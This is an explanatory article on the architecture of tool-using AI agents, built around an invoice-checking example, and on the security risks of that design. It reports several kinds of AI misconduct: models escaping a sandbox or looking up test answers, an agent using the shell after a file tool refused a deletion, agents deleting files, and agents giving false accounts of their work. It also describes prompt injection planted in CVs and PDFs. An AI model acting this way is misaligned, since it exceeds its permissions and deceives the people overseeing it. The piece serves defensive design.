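# AI agents with file, API and Python tools: how they are built and what risks the design creates

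## What a tool-using agent is

A tool-using AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. A language model is a neural network that continues text, so it cannot open a file, query a database or send an email on its own. A developer turns it into an agent by adding software that scans its output for requests, performs them and returns the results to the model as text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

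Engineers call the software around the model the harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agents, most of them for programming, and defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which is everything except the model. The harness assembles the text that the model receives, runs the actions and enforces limits. Developers can build a harness with an orchestration framework, a library such as LangChain, but none of the eleven agents imports one; their developers wrote their own loops. The smallest agent, Mini-SWE-Agent, needs about 100 lines of Python.

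The harness offers the model tools, which are programs that each take a fixed set of arguments. A tool might read a given file, search for a given phrase, or send a given message to a given address. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is structured output that names the tool and fills in its arguments. The harness then executes the call. The model's output therefore always passes through ordinary code before it has any effect in the world, and that code can block the call.

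### An agent that checks invoices

A company might use an agent to check its suppliers' invoices, which arrive as PDFs and which a clerk saves to a folder. The finance manager starts the job with one sentence, "Reconcile this week's invoices and query any discrepancy." The agent reads each invoice and looks up the matching purchase in the company's ledger through the accounting system's API (application programming interface, a set of requests that one program can make of another). It runs a short Python script to check that the line items, tax and totals agree, and emails the supplier if they do not.

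| Tool | What it adds to the model's text | What it can change or send |
|---|---|---|
| File reader | Invoices that suppliers wrote | Nothing, if it can only read |
| Accounting API | Purchases, payments, bank details | Ledger entries, if the company grants write access |
| Python | Results of calculations | Whatever the sandbox permits |
| Email | Suppliers' replies, if it can read the inbox | Messages to any address the harness allows |

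The folder is the agent's workspace, where it is allowed to work with files. The agent needs credentials to use the ledger and the mail server. These are passwords, keys or access grants that let it act on a service. Its Python code runs in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach.

### How a language model extends text

Most current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for two models that anyone can download. The network uses the sequence so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software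 picks one of the likely tokens, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. The model produces emails, Python scripts and tool calls the same way.

The next token can depend on earlier ones because of a mechanism called attention. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (2,880 of them in the gpt-oss models), and combines it with information about the token's position. In every layer, each position then computes three more vectors from its own: a query, a key and a value. A position multiplies its query with the keys of the positions before it, and with its own, to get a score for each. High scores mean that the earlier token matters here. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole step is

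$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key vector. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large in long vectors, and the softmax function turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose three tokens get scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax converts these to weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the position receives a blend of the three value vectors in those proportions. For tokens that come later in the sequence, Vaswani and colleagues set the score to minus infinity, which makes the weight zero, so information flows only forward.

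A model repeats this many times. The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers, each with 64 sets of queries. Half of the layers cover only the most recent 128 tokens, and the other half cover the full sequence, up to 131,072 tokens. The full-sequence layers let a remark on the first page of a long contract change a word the model writes 100,000 tokens later.

The attention formula has no term for who wrote a token. Softmax gives every token the model can attend to some weight above zero, and training determines which weights are large. The model processes a line in a supplier's PDF with the same arithmetic as the finance manager's request.

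### Rules, requests and files in one sequence

The context is all the text the model receives for one response, and the model's context window limits how long that text can be. When the invoice agent starts, the harness puts the company's rules (such as writing only to addresses on file), descriptions of the four tools and the manager's sentence in the context. After the model calls the file reader, the harness appends the text of the first invoice, and the model continues from there.

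Role labels mark the parts of the sequence, and these labels are themselves tokens. OpenAI's (2025) guide to the message format of the gpt-oss models lists five roles: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool. Token number 200006 opens a message, 200008 separates the header (which names the role) from the content, and 200007 closes the message. In the guide's worked example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. One unbroken sequence holds the system rules, the definitions of the weather functions, the user's question, the model's reasoning, its tool call and the tool's reply that the day is sunny. In the invoice agent, the supplier's text occupies the same position as the tool's reply. Other model families mark the same roles with different tokens, as *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents, so a developer who assembles the sequence by hand has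 to match the format the model was trained on.

The labels indicate which instructions take priority. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to settle conflicts between instructions in the order system, developer, user, assistant, tool, so the invoice, as a tool result, has the lowest priority. But models learn this ranking through training and can fail to follow it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models do not reliably use labels to identify where a text came from, and also respond to how the text reads.

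Prompt injection occurs when a model treats text from an outsider as an instruction. David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter whose system asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it. The recruiter meant the CV as data, but the model may follow the hidden line because it only predicts the next token and has no built-in boundary between data and instructions. A supplier could hide an instruction in a PDF in the same way.

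Older technologies had this weakness too, and engineers fixed it in some of them. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how telephone networks carried voices and control signals on the same channel, so callers could control the switch by whistling. In the 1980s, a new signalling system moved the control signals to a separate channel. Parameterised queries similarly stop a database engine from running a user's input as a command. A transformer has no separate channel for commands. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fixed as completely, and recommends limiting what a successful injection can do. Nobody has proved such a fix impossible, but a company that uses an agent now has to plan for some injections to succeed.

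### From ReAct to OpenClaw

The loop of model and tools predates the products that made it familiar. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) showed Google's PaLM-540B model a few worked examples in which written thoughts alternated with actions and their results. Each new item was added to the context for the next step. For question answering, the model could only fetch the opening of a Wikipedia page, find a phrase in it, and finish with an answer, so it could do little harm beyond answering wrongly. Searching helped the model with facts. In a sample that the researchers labelled by hand, invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures when the model only reasoned, and none when it could also search. But with search the model made more reasoning errors, sometimes repeating the same thought and action endlessly, and on one of the two question sets it scored slightly lower than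 with reasoning alone (27.4 against 29.4).

ReAct relied on examples in the prompt, whereas *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained the model to call tools. A language model proposed API calls at many points in ordinary text, software ran them, and the researchers kept only those whose results made the following words easier to predict. They then trained a model on the text with these calls inserted. When this model wrote a certain marker, software paused generation, ran the call, inserted the result and resumed generation. The model had five tools (question answering, Wikipedia search, a calculator, a calendar and translation), none of which could alter anything. The researchers also limited it to one call per input so that it could not keep calling tools forever.

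Auto-GPT, released by the developer Toran Bruce Richards in March 2023, became one of the first widely discussed agents. It used OpenAI's models, browsed the web, managed files and split a user's goal into smaller tasks without waiting for the next command.

In 2024, research turned to the form that an agent's actions should take. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) proposed CodeAct, in which the model acts by writing Python. An interpreter runs the code and returns the output, which the model can use to correct itself. Success rates were up to 20 percentage points higher than for agents that wrote their actions as text or JSON (a structured data format), with up to 30% fewer actions. The drawback is that Python can do whatever its environment allows, whereas a calculator tool can only calculate. *SWE-agent* (2024) gave the model file viewers and editors designed for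 its use. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) credits this design with significantly improving agents' ability to navigate a code repository, edit it and run its tests.

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex offered programmers the same ingredients, with access to files and to the shell, the command line through which a user controls a computer. OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025, extended them to the rest of a person's affairs. By May 2026, more than 360,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred it. According to Pirch and colleagues, agents of this kind work across local files, shell commands, email, calendars, web services and other accounts, and need the user's credentials to do so. They can also install skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with code, that teach an agent a task.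 In the three years between ReAct's Wikipedia lookups and an assistant with access to its user's email, the loop changed much less than the tools.

### Three sources of harm

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that the same words can be harmless in a chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. An agent's tools determine how much damage a bad action can do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes three origins of bad actions: the user, the model and an outside attacker.

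A user can misuse an agent through malice or carelessness. An employee might tell the invoice agent to approve a padded bill from a friend's firm, or a manager in a hurry might tell it to skip the check on bank details.

A model can also do harm that nobody asked for. It may make a mistake, such as reading a decimal comma as a thousands separator and demanding a refund from a supplier who owes nothing. Or it may overstep. For example, a model asked to reconcile a ledger with an invoice might edit the ledger until they match. Anthropic reports that its models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and have searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. Better models make fewer plain mistakes, but the risk of harm remains because they are also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

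An outside attacker, such as a supplier or someone posing as one, doesn't need an account at the company, only a way to get a document into the folder. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list seven kinds of attacker, including this one, who controls content that the system will later read. Others tamper with the plug-ins and packages that an agent depends on, or abuse an insider's access. They also separate prompt injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety rules. An injected request to email a price list to a stranger may break no such rule, but it is harmful because the company never made the request.

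A harmful instruction can be written by a third party and still reach the agent through its user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee a ready-made prompt that included a harmful step, and the employee ran it. A filter that looks for commands in external documents can't catch this because the request comes from the user.

A system's attack surface is every point at which an outsider can influence it or extract something from it. For the invoice agent, these points include the PDFs, suppliers' replies, any ledger field containing text a supplier wrote, and the packages that the Python code loads. Each new tool tends to add more. The oldest defence is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs. If the agent's credential can read the ledger but not write to it, the agent can't change the ledger, whether the attempt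 results from a dishonest employee, a model error or a forged invoice. Anthropic observes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that writes to a live system. However, an invoice agent with read-only access can find an error in the ledger but needs a clerk to correct it.

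## Building the loop that turns model output into actions

An agent finishes a job by repeating a loop of model calls and actions many times. In OpenAI's Codex, one turn includes everything between a user's message and the agent's final reply, and it can contain hundreds of tool calls (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

### What the model receives

Codex opens a turn by sending OpenAI's server a request with three main fields: instructions, tools and input. The instructions are general rules for the particular model. The input is a list of items, such as messages and the results of earlier actions. The server puts its own system message first, followed by the tools, the instructions and the input.

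A tool definition gives the tool's name, a description and its parameters. In simplified form, the invoice agent's email tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "description": "Send a message to a supplier about an invoice.",
  "parameters": {
    "to": "string",
    "subject": "string",
    "body": "string"
  },
  "required": ["to", "subject", "body"]
}
```

The model relies on the text of each tool's definition to choose a tool and fill in the arguments. The harness uses the same definition to check what the model wrote.

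Each message has one of the roles that the gpt-oss models use, and the roles have the same order of authority. Codex's input begins with a developer message that describes the sandbox and explains when to request permission. The sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool. Other programs can offer Codex tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to agents, and those programs have to enforce their own limits.

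The user's standing instructions, the current folder and the request itself follow any further developer instructions, in that order. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex collects standing instructions from several places, including files named AGENTS.md in the project's folders. These instructions get the user role, so anyone who can edit such a file can write with the user's authority. An invoice harness should therefore load its instruction files from a folder that suppliers' documents never reach.

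### From tool call to result

The model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call, and each call has its own identifier. Codex runs the call, then appends the model's reasoning, the call and the output to the input. The output carries the same identifier, so the model can match it to the call. Codex then sends the longer list back to the model, and the turn ends when the model responds without a tool call. In outline:

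```
context = rules + tool definitions + user's request

repeat up to MAX_STEPS times:
    response = model(context)
    add response to context
    if response contains no tool call:
        show response to the user and stop
    for each tool call in response:
        if the call is malformed or forbidden:
            result = error message
        else:
            result = output of the tool
        add result to context

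tell the user that the agent hit its step limit
```

Suppose a supplier bills the company for 40 boxes of paper at £12.50 each. With 20% tax, the total is £600. The company ordered the boxes at £11.50, which comes to £552 with tax. The agent might handle the invoice in six model calls:

| Model call | Tool call | What the harness does | What it adds to the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the invoice | Checks that the file is in the workspace, then reads it | 40 boxes at £12.50, total £600 |
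| 2 | Look up the purchase | Queries the ledger with a read-only credential | 40 boxes at £11.50, and the supplier's email address on file |
| 3 | Run a Python script | Runs it in the sandbox | Expected total £552, difference £48 |
| 4 | Email the address printed on the invoice | Refuses, because the address is not on file | An error message with the reason |
| 5 | Email the address on file | Sends the message | Confirmation |
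| 6 | None | Ends the turn | The model's report to the finance manager |

At the fourth call, code compared the address with the ledger and blocked the email. If the company had written this rule only in the model's instructions, the email could have gone to whatever address the PDF gave. The check would be unnecessary if the tool took a supplier number instead of an address, because the harness would look up the address itself and the model could not supply a different one.

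The harness also has to catch malformed calls. The programming agent Pi discards every tool call in a response that hit the length limit, because incomplete arguments can still look valid. For example, a refund of 12,500 could arrive as 125. Another agent, Hermes, repairs some mistakes, such as a number the model wrote as text. That is convenient for a page number but risky for the amount "1.250", which means 1.25 in Britain and 1,250 in Germany. For amounts, it is safer to return an error message so the model can check the invoice and try again.

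The report in the sixth call is also only text, so the model could write that it had queried the £48 when it had sent nothing. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) treats false reports of success as a central reason for having a harness, and recommends that ordinary code compare the agent's claims with the actual state of things. Hermes does a version of this. If the model changed code files but has no fresh evidence that the changes work, the harness rejects its final answer and keeps the loop running. An invoice harness could compare the report with the log of sent emails.

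Some loops never reach a final answer. Google's Gemini CLI stops after five identical tool calls or 100 rounds. OpenCode has no step limit by default, but asks the user what to do after three identical calls. Pi deliberately has neither a step limit nor a check for repeated calls. An unattended invoice agent needs a hard limit, because nobody is there to stop it from emailing the same supplier repeatedly.

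### How the context grows

The model keeps no record between calls, so Codex sends the entire history each time. Suppose the invoice agent starts with 10,000 tokens of rules, definitions and requests, and each step adds 500. The 100th call comes after 99 additions and sends 10,000 + 99 × 500 = 59,500 tokens. For n calls, with S starting tokens and a tokens added per step, the total is

$$nS + a\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

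which gives 3,475,000 tokens for 100 calls. For 200 calls it gives 11,950,000, more than three times as many, because the second term grows with the square of the number of calls.

Prompt caching avoids most of the repeated computation. In a transformer, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vectors for the first 10,000 tokens stay the same whatever comes after them. The server can store these vectors and reuse them if a new request begins with exactly the same tokens. With perfect caching, the model would process about 59,500 input tokens from scratch over the 100 calls, instead of 3,475,000.

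A change near the beginning of the prompt means the cache can't be used for anything after it. Bolin lists changes that can cause this in Codex, including switching the model, the set of tools or the sandbox settings. An early version of Codex's MCP support caused cache misses because it listed the tools in an inconsistent order.

Caching therefore affects how a harness changes an agent's permissions. When a user changes the sandbox settings mid-conversation, Codex leaves the original permissions message in place and appends a new one. The context then contains both the old and new permissions, so the code that enforces permissions has to change at the same moment.

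A developer might also want to withdraw the email tool after the agent has read a suspicious document. Deleting the tool's definition before the 80th call would force the model to process up to 49,500 tokens again. The harness can instead leave the definition in place and refuse every call to the tool, which blocks email just as effectively and preserves the cache.

### Compaction

Caching saves computation but doesn't shorten the context. The invoice agent would fill the gpt-oss models' window of 131,072 tokens after about 240 calls. Most harnesses avoid this through compaction, which replaces the history with something shorter. If the harness condenses the first 80 steps into a 3,000-token summary, the 81st call sends 13,000 tokens instead of 50,000.

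Codex automatically compacts a conversation that passes a set length. In an early version, the user triggered compaction and the model wrote a summary that became the new input. Codex now calls a dedicated service, which returns a shorter list of items. One of these items is encrypted, so a company that uses Codex cannot read everything the agent has kept.

Seven of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined have a model summarise the history once it reaches a threshold. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) found seven strategies for handling a growing history among thirteen open-source programming agents. Mini-SWE-Agent does not shorten the history and crashes when the context window is full. SWE-agent keeps the first and most recent results and drops the rest. Cline lets the model decide when to summarise. Prometheus avoids the problem by giving each stage of the work its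 own message list.

A summary tends to keep conclusions and drop the evidence for them. If the model misreads an invoice total at the 30th call, it may detect the mistake at the 40th because the invoice is still in the context. After compaction, only the wrong total may remain. Pi and OpenCode also use the old summary to write the next one, so an error can carry over.

A planted instruction can survive compaction in the same way, and may become more persuasive. Suppose a supplier's PDF falsely states that the company must use a new bank account from now on. At first this text is labelled as a tool result, the lowest rank. When the model summarises the conversation, it may write "the supplier's bank details have changed" without mentioning that the claim came from a PDF. Barbaste and colleagues, like Rombaut, read source code but did not run the agents, so neither study measured how often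 this happens. Gemini CLI makes an extra model call to check whether its summary has lost critical information, but that check would not catch a false statement that the summary kept.

Some harnesses limit the damage. Mistral Vibe puts the user's earlier messages back next to the summary, so the original request stays in the context word for word. OpenHands keeps the full record of events outside the context, where a person can trace a claim to its source. The invoice agent should also reread bank details from the ledger right before any step that depends on them, even if its summary includes them.

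### What harnesses have in common

Barbaste and colleagues worked mostly from the July 2026 releases of their eleven harnesses. For Claude Code they used a copy of the source that had been in circulation since March. They had studied eight of the systems in April too, and compared the two versions. They sorted each harness's code into seven subsystems:

| Subsystem | Task | A minimal form | A larger form |
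|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Alternates model calls and actions | A simple loop (Mini-SWE-Agent) | A permanent log of events, with tools that can run in parallel (OpenHands) |
| Model integration | Assembles the prompt and contacts the model | One template and one library call (Mini-SWE-Agent) | Profiles for 29 model providers (Hermes) |
| Tools | Defines and runs actions | The shell alone (Mini-SWE-Agent) | 43 tools, some of which load only when needed (Claude Code) |
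| Memory and context | Decides what the model receives | The full history (Mini-SWE-Agent) | Notes that a background agent keeps between sessions (Codex) |
| Safety and permissions | Blocks actions or asks for approval | Limits on cost and steps (Mini-SWE-Agent) | Written rules, a second model as reviewer and a sandbox (Codex) |
| Orchestration | Starts and coordinates sub-agents | None (Aider) | Sub-agents that start their own sub-agents (Claude Code) |
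| Extensibility | Lets users add capabilities | Interchangeable Python components (Mini-SWE-Agent) | A marketplace for plug-ins (Codex) |

Mini-SWE-Agent has 100 lines of code, yet it scores in the same range as harnesses about a thousand times larger on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software bugs. The scores come from different models, so they cannot be used to rank the harnesses, but they suggest that an agent needs very little code to complete tasks. Barbaste and colleagues found that most of the code in the large systems serves other purposes, such as safety, error recovery and the user interface. Macedo's definition sets a stricter minimum, requiring a loop, tools, active management of the context and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows instructions. Mini-SWE-Agent has step limits but never removes anything from its context, so it would not meet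 the context management requirement.

A growing harness doesn't necessarily make the agent better. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of the programming agent Qwen Code on 50 tasks, using the same model throughout. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls, with no statistically significant improvement in the number of bugs fixed, though a test of 50 tasks could easily miss a small gain. Changes to context management were among those most often associated with worse results, and every harmful change the researchers documented had passed the project's automated checks. A company should therefore keep its harness on a fixed version and repeat its own tests before each update, even if the model stays the same.

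Six of the thirteen agents in Rombaut's sample also appear in Barbaste and colleagues' sample, but Rombaut's includes more research agents. It leaves out Claude Code, whose source Anthropic has not published. Rombaut identified five patterns that developers use to build loops: alternating thought and action as in ReAct, testing and repairing, planning before acting, making several attempts, and searching a tree of possible actions. Eleven of the thirteen agents combine at least two of these patterns.

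The agents also differ in what chooses the next step. In nine of them, the model does. In Aider, the user picks the files and starts each round. Agentless and AutoCodeRover follow a sequence of stages that their developers wrote. Prometheus lets the model choose tools within a stage, but ordinary code determines which stage comes next.

### When to use a framework

Barbaste and colleagues found that none of the eleven harnesses runs on an orchestration framework. They checked the harnesses' dependency lists and searched about four million lines of code for LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen, CrewAI and a dozen others. Surprised by the result, they spent several weeks looking for counterexamples. The closest were Aider's optional help feature, which can use LlamaIndex to search Aider's manual, and OpenCode's use of a library from the company Vercel to communicate with models. Gemini CLI uses neither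 of Google's two frameworks.

Barbaste and colleagues think developers avoid frameworks because extra layers of code make it harder to see what the model received, and mistakes are serious when an agent edits real software. Their explanation is plausible, but their study did not test it. Their sample is also mostly popular programming agents, many of them from companies that can afford to write and maintain everything themselves.

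Prometheus is a clear exception in Rombaut's sample. It uses LangGraph to define its stages and the permitted moves between them as a graph, which the framework can inspect, save and resume. Each stage has its own tools. The editing stage has five, while the stage that verifies a repair can only run commands. A framework like this would also be useful for checking invoices, because the stages are known in advance and the agent may have to save its progress and wait days for a supplier's answer.

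Framework vendors now also offer complete harnesses, such as LangChain's Deep Agents. Anthropic went in the opposite direction and released Claude Code's harness as a library, the Claude Agent SDK. Whichever route they take, developers need to be able to record the exact context of every model call and refuse a tool call before it runs.

### Risks that come from the loop

An agent's model chooses each action while the program runs, whereas in a conventional program the developer decides the possible orders of actions in advance. Six calls with four tools allow 4,096 sequences of tools, before counting the arguments. No developer can review all of them, so the checks have to work for each call in any order.

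The alternative is to give the model fewer choices. AutoCodeRover's search stage has eight tools that only read or search. The company could likewise let ordinary code fetch each purchase and compare the totals, and use the model only to read the PDF and draft the email. The agent would then cope badly with surprises, such as one invoice that covers three orders, and would have to pass more of them to a clerk.

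Rules in the prompt are another weak point. OpenCode's description of its editing tool says that an edit will fail unless the model has read the file first, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that enforces this. Prompt rules can also disappear in an update. In April 2026, every prompt in their sample that mentioned the version-control program Git told the model not to commit changes (record them in the project's history) on its own initiative. By July, Mistral Vibe had replaced the ban with instructions on how to commit, and Codex's newest prompts no longer included it. The builder of an invoice agent should be able to point to the code that enforces each rule whose violation would cost money.

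The shared context creates a further risk, because the result of one action can influence every later one. If the agent handles 20 invoices in one run, the first supplier's PDF is still in the context when the model emails the twentieth. An instruction in that PDF can affect that email, and the model might reveal one supplier's prices to another by mistake.

Separate runs prevent both if they share no files or notes through which the text could return. They are also cheaper, because twenty runs of five calls each send 1,100,000 tokens in total, while a single run of 100 calls sends 3,475,000. But the agent can no longer notice that two invoices bill for the same delivery. Ordinary code can search the ledger for duplicates instead.

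### Sub-agents

An agent can also start other agents through a tool call. The model writes a task in plain language as the tool's argument, and the harness runs a second loop to carry out the task and returns the sub-agent's final message as the result. Nine of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied can do this, although Pi needs an extension for it. Sub-agents keep long searches out of the main context and can work in parallel, but they use a lot of tokens. Barbaste and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that its research system, which runs sub-agents in parallel, uses about 15 times as many tokens as a chat.

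A sub-agent can do as much harm as its inherited access allows, and harnesses handle inheritance differently. Codex passes on the parent's sandbox and its rules for running commands, along with all, some or none of the conversation. Hermes starts the sub-agent with an empty conversation and gives it no tool that the parent lacks. It also blocks six tools, so by default a sub-agent cannot start further agents or write to long-term memory. OpenCode passes on the parent's prohibitions and its rules about outside folders, so any other approval requirement must come from the sub-agent's own settings. In Claude Code, a background sub-agent cannot show the user permission requests, and the harness denies them.

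If the invoice agent uses a sub-agent to read PDFs, the sub-agent needs only the file reader. With all four of the parent's tools, it could follow an instruction planted in a PDF and send an email. Removing the email tool prevents this, but the sub-agent's answer still enters the parent's context, where a false bank account number can cause harm later. The parent should treat that answer as no more trustworthy than the PDF.

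Limits also have to cover the whole group of agents. If each agent is limited to 100 model calls and each of the parent's calls starts a sub-agent, the job can run to 10,100 calls. Codex withholds the tools for starting sub-agents once it reaches a maximum depth, whereas Pi's extension does not count depth.

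## Giving the agent access to files

The invoice agent starts with one file tool, which reads suppliers' PDFs. To save a weekly report or correct a spreadsheet, it would also need tools that search, write and edit files. The model specifies the file for each tool with a path, which is text that gives the file's location.

### Reading, searching and editing

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's Read tool returns a file's text with line numbers, up to 25,000 tokens per call by default. If a text file is longer, the model gets the first part and a notice that there is more. The tool reads PDFs of more than 10 pages in ranges of up to 20 pages. An agent that stopped after the first range of a 30-page invoice could calculate the wrong total even if it read those pages correctly.

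The agent can search for files by name with Glob, which returns at most 100 files, or by content with Grep. Grep skips files that the project's Git settings exclude, so an empty result doesn't prove that the text is absent.

A write tool creates a file or replaces an existing one entirely, while an edit tool changes part of an existing file. A model that uses a write tool to correct one line of a 2,000-line payment list has to reproduce the other 1,999 lines and may lose some. Claude Code's Edit tool replaces an old passage with a new one. The old passage must match the file exactly, including spaces, and must occur only once unless the model uses the option to replace every occurrence. If a report mentions £600 twice, an agent that tries to change "£600" to "£552" gets an error and has to quote more of the surrounding text.

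Other harnesses are more tolerant. Barbaste and colleagues found that Hermes tries nine ways of matching the old passage, each looser than the last, and that Gemini CLI uses a model to repair an edit that failed. These methods save retries when a model gets code indentation slightly wrong. Exact matching is better for a payment list, where two lines may differ by a single digit.

### Checking that a path is in the workspace

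A harness can't determine where a file is from the text of its path alone. Two dots in a path mean "the folder above", so a path that starts with the workspace's name can still lead out of it. A path can also lead out through a symbolic link, which is an entry in one folder that points to a file or folder somewhere else. Comparing text also fails when folders have similar names. For example, `/work/invoices-old` begins with `/work/invoices` but is a different folder.

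The harness therefore has to resolve the path first, which means following the dots and links to the real location. In outline:

```
real = location of path after following ".." and links

if real cannot be determined:               refuse
if path or real matches a deny rule:        refuse
if path or real is outside the workspace:   refuse
open the file
if path no longer leads to real:            refuse
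```

Claude Code follows this pattern. Anthropic says a deny rule applies if either the requested path or the real location matches it, whereas an allow rule applies only if both do. If a link inside the workspace points to a private key outside it, a deny rule covering the key still blocks access, and an allow rule covering only the workspace doesn't grant it. The last line of the outline covers changes made after the check but before the harness opens the file, when another program could replace a folder with a link. A new file has no location to resolve yet, so the harness resolves the folder that will contain it.

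### The shell as a second route

An agent with a shell or Python can reach the same files without using the file tools. A control on one route does not automatically cover the other, according to the University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code.

Claude Code applies its file rules to common shell commands that it recognises, such as `cat`, which prints a file. But Anthropic warns that the rules don't apply to a Python script that opens files itself, and recommends a sandbox for that. On macOS and Linux, Claude Code now leaves out its Glob and Grep search tools by default and searches through the shell, so a company that wants to log or restrict searches has to do it there.

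The invoice agent has this problem because it runs Python. Blocking the payroll folder in the file reader doesn't protect it if the agent can still open it with Python. The operating system has to enforce the same file restrictions on every program the agent starts.

Codex uses operating-system controls to limit its writes to the active workspace by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Its limits on reading are less certain. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes rules that block particular files even inside a folder the agent can otherwise use. But Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide for its staff and students, warns that as of April 2026 Codex could read almost anything on the computer however it was configured. OpenAI may have changed this since. A builder can check by putting a harmless test file outside the permitted folders and trying to read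 it through every tool the agent has.

### How agents lose and damage files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is programmers' slang for letting an agent act without approval.) Of these reports, 205 were issues filed on GitHub, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). The paper excludes duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action.

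Researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a flaw without demonstrated harm. In the first two groups, 44% of cases involved overwritten or corrupted files, 39% involved deleted files or data, and 17% involved leaked secrets. The harm reached beyond the project folder in 42% of cases. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent.

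The agents could not be relied on to report the damage. In the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened, 21% acknowledged the harm, and 11% gave a false account, such as invented test results.

Zhong and colleagues traced the causes to the model in 168 reports, the harness in 218 and the user in 105. One report can have several causes:

| Cause | Reports | Example |
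|---|---|---|
| The model took a wrong action | 130 | It deleted files that the user wanted to archive |
| The model didn't follow an instruction | 56 | Compaction had removed the instruction from the context |
| Prompt injection | 21 | A web page got the agent to leak secrets |
| A guardrail failed | 147 | A file tool refused to delete a file, so the agent used the shell |
| A fixed policy didn't suit the task | 130 | A user turned off delete protection to remove duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project |
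| The user had approved everything in advance | 80 | The user wanted to avoid hundreds of requests |
| The approval request didn't show the effect | 31 | The request named a script but not what the script would do |

The second route through the shell accounts for 77 of the guardrail failures. In another 52, a filter judged a command by its text. Such filters fail because many different commands can delete a file, and the same command can do different things depending on its options.

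Public reports can't be used to estimate how often agents damage files, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without trouble. The counts per product partly reflect how many people use each one. Prompt injection appears in only 7% of the reports, but it may be undercounted, since a user whose agent quietly sent away a password may never find out. The study establishes that an agent can destroy a folder without any attacker involved, so a company that screened every PDF for planted instructions would still need to protect its files from the agent's mistakes.

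### Limiting and undoing changes

The cheapest protection is to make the originals read-only. The invoice agent can read the folder of incoming PDFs and write its reports to another folder, so no mistake can alter an invoice. Other tasks need more access, and each way of containing it has a price:

| Choice | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only folder | Originals | Someone else has to make corrections to them |
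| Protected paths inside a writable folder | Settings and history; Codex protects `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` | The list has to include every sensitive path |
| Working copy | Originals, until a person accepts the changes | Storage, and a merge if the originals change in the meantime |
| Git history | Files that Git tracks | It misses ignored files and everything outside the project, and an agent can delete the history |
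| A filesystem with snapshots, such as ZFS | Everything on it | The company has to move its data there, and a rollback may undo other people's work |
| OverlayFS, which keeps changes in a separate layer | Files beneath the layer | Renaming a file copies it whole, and file access slows as snapshots accumulate |

Some harnesses take snapshots themselves. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenCode keeps a hidden Git repository for each project and records the files at the start and end of each step. Mistral Vibe makes a checkpoint at each user message. Pi lets a user return to an earlier point in the conversation but doesn't restore the files. The model may then continue from a context that still includes a spreadsheet the agent has since deleted.

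Undo can restore a deleted file, but no storage system can take back a password that the model has read and sent elsewhere.

### A filesystem built for agents

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS to combine review, undo and access rules. It sits between the agent and the computer's normal filesystem. Every command the agent runs goes through it, so it treats the shell and Python the same way as the file tools.

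When a command changes a file, YoloFS stores the new contents separately and leaves the original unchanged. A map in memory points each changed path to a stored file or to another location in the original filesystem, or marks it as absent. If the agent renames a one-gigabyte archive, for example, YoloFS points the new name to the old location and marks the old name as absent, so it doesn't copy any of the archive's data.

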